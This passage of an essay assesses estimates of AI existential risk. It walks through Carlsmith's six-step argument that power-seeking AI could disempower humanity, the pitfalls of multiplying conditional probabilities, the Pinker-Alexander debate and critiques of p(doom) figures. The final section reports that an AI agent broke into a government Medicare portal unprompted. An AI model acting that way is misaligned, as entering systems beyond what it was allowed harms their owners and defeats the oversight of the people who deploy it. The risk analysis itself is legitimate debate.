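The 12 percent figure isn't evidence for Hubinger's view, because the formula assumes a 50 percent chance of extinction in the first year, and 70 years of survival are too few to outweigh that assumption. Both calculations also treat survival as evidence of lower risk, although anyone who makes them will always find that humanity has survived so far.

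Without a usable base rate, a high credence has to rest mostly on an argument.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, complain that people who fear AI have no standard argument that critics could answer. The nearest thing to one is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith breaks an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

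| Step | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but which still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
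| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* notes that he raised his estimate to more than ten percent a year later. Doubling the figure doesn't require a dramatic change of mind. If the first five probabilities were 75, 90, 50, 70 and 45 percent, the product would be just over ten percent.

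Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, went through the steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 percent and later thought 4 percent was closer. He considered the difference from Carlsmith's 5 percent tiny compared with their uncertainty.

### How multiplying can mislead

The calculation can easily come out too low, partly because it covers only one route to disaster. The Alignment Newsletter says Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for other routes.

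Another reason is that people may forget to assume the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that two steps each have a 90 percent chance if it is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying gives 25 percent. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, which makes the second more likely. The right answer is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01, or 41 percent.

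The same mistake can make the result too high. If AI does a trillion dollars of damage, frightened governments may impose strict controls, which would make the fifth step less likely. Leaving out a step also makes the result too high. If a disaster also requires AI to keep its own power stations running, and there is a 50 percent chance that it could, the true risk is half the product.

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the psychologist's complaint that worried people build long chains of reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Few people like to assign 1 percent to a step that somebody has just explained to them in detail, so a weak six-step argument can end up with a sizeable probability.

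People on the other side object to describing the danger as a chain. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report but thought it more natural to ask in how many ways things could go wrong. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, similarly would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

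If safety requires five successes, each with an 80 percent chance, humanity has only about a 33 percent chance of reaching it and a 67 percent chance of doom. But this is right only if all five are necessary. If a treaty would protect people even when alignment research fails, multiplying their chances of success exaggerates the danger. The best check is to do the calculation both ways and ask why the answers differ.

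The same method shows what someone would have to believe to agree with Hubinger. Suppose superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of arriving soon enough to kill everyone within ten years. Suppose also that if it does arrive by then, humans have a 40 percent chance of losing control of it, and that if they lose control, it has a 45 percent chance of killing everyone within the ten years. Multiplying these gives about an 11 percent chance of extinction within ten years.

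None of those numbers is absurd, but the last one needs a separate argument, because an AI that had taken control might have no reason to kill the last few million people, or might take decades to do so. A credence above ten percent in some existential catastrophe this century is considerably easier to defend, because the catastrophe need not kill everyone and has much more time to happen. I think both credences are reasonable, but a credence above ten percent in extinction within ten years is near the top of what the published arguments can support.

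### Pinker and Alexander on superintelligence

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such events reward quips more than truth, so they argued in open letters instead. Pinker says in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three.

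Pinker thinks most doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow until it amounts to omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and it has to observe and experiment to learn about the world.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He adds that different mental abilities tend to go together in people, in other animals and across generations of AI. He also lists occasions since 2019 on which Pinker doubted that AI would improve much. For example, when models couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table, Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures, but they did.

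Alexander clearly has the stronger argument about progress. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because the most impressive recent results are in mathematics, where thinking alone is nearly enough. Designing a virus that kills everyone presumably takes laboratory work, which is slow and leaves traces.

Alexander's argument about intelligence mostly supports Carlsmith's first step. People who accept it can still disagree about whether advanced AI would seek power and whether humans could stop it. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary of the exchange, describes one such disagreement, in which Pinker takes comfort in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control.

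### Whether anyone should give a number

Robbins reports that Pinker dismissed Alexander's estimate as "moods with decimal points". Other critics object to all such estimates, high or low.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that combining many people's hunches only turns a lot of baseless numbers into one. On the tournament's resolved questions, though, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. Combining forecasts helps when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. It wouldn't help if everyone were ignorant of the same thing, which is quite possible with superintelligence.

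Gold objects that giving a number makes listeners assume the speaker is an expert, and points out that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that neither he nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. Gold also recommends a response by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who considers it irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear. Cantrill's complaint would also apply to a warning without a number, so it is more a reason to stay silent than to leave out the number, and staying silent is also irresponsible if the danger is real.

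Harford worries instead that even an accurate number may be useless. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but forgot to ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, two officials could agree on a ten percent risk and have no idea what to do about it. Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulation.

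The usual reply is that people's decisions imply a probability, whether or not they state it. Under Charles Jones's main assumptions, spending money to reduce the risk is worthwhile if the risk exceeds about a third of one percent. A government that spends nothing is therefore acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the money wouldn't help. Nobody can check the government's figure if officials refuse to discuss it.

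This reply doesn't require a precise figure. An official who thinks the risk is somewhere between 1 and 30 percent knows enough to decide whether to fund safety research, because every number in that range is above the cutoff under Jones's assumptions. But if she thinks a ban on superintelligence is justified only above ten percent, she can't decide whether to support one from that range. She needs to narrow it or find a policy that makes sense either way.

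She also needs to know how much each policy would change the risk. AI forecasters may eventually help with that, but Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

Tracking estimates over time can be useful even if their level is doubtful. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, compares these estimates with surveys of expected inflation, which economists have collected since the 1960s. The comparison is generous to the extinction estimates, since inflation forecasts can be checked against figures published every month. But if the same people's estimates doubled in a year, it would be worth asking them why.

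Gold and Harford are right that a company researcher who says only "ten percent" informs the public poorly. If the researcher also gives the outcome, the deadline and the probability of each step, other people can find the part they disagree with.

### What the events of 2026 should change

AI progressed much faster in 2026 than most forecasters expected, and AI agents caused some alarming security incidents. These events should change people's views differently, depending on why they held them.

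People who were calm because they expected slow progress have the most reason to revise their estimates. Suppose someone accepts the expert panel's median estimates of a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid, and treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If she used to give rapid progress a 20 percent chance and now gives it 60, her overall estimate should rise from 3.6 to 6.8 percent. Someone like Alexander, who already expected rapid progress, should hardly change his estimate.

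The incidents matter more to people who wanted real-world evidence. Harford mentions an attack on the servers of the AI company Hugging Face that relied on a language model. An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian Medicare portal. Korman argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) that the Medicare breach shows a mundane danger, which AI companies make worse by fixating on a future machine god. He may be right about the companies' priorities, but an agent that breaks into a government website without anyone asking it to is also a small example of what safety researchers have predicted. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would sway them.

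A few break-ins shouldn't raise a sceptic's credence to ten percent. Suppose she starts at 0.12 percent and thinks such incidents are five times as likely if AI will eventually cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't. Her credence should rise to 0.6 percent. To reach ten percent, she would need evidence about 92 times as likely if AI will cause such a catastrophe as if it won't. Break-ins are much weaker evidence than that, because careless engineering could also cause them.

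Researchers who were already worried have less to learn from the incidents, since they expected them. A few may even have reason to lower their estimates of the risk, because they wrongly predicted that an AI able to solve a Millennium Problem would already have escaped human control.
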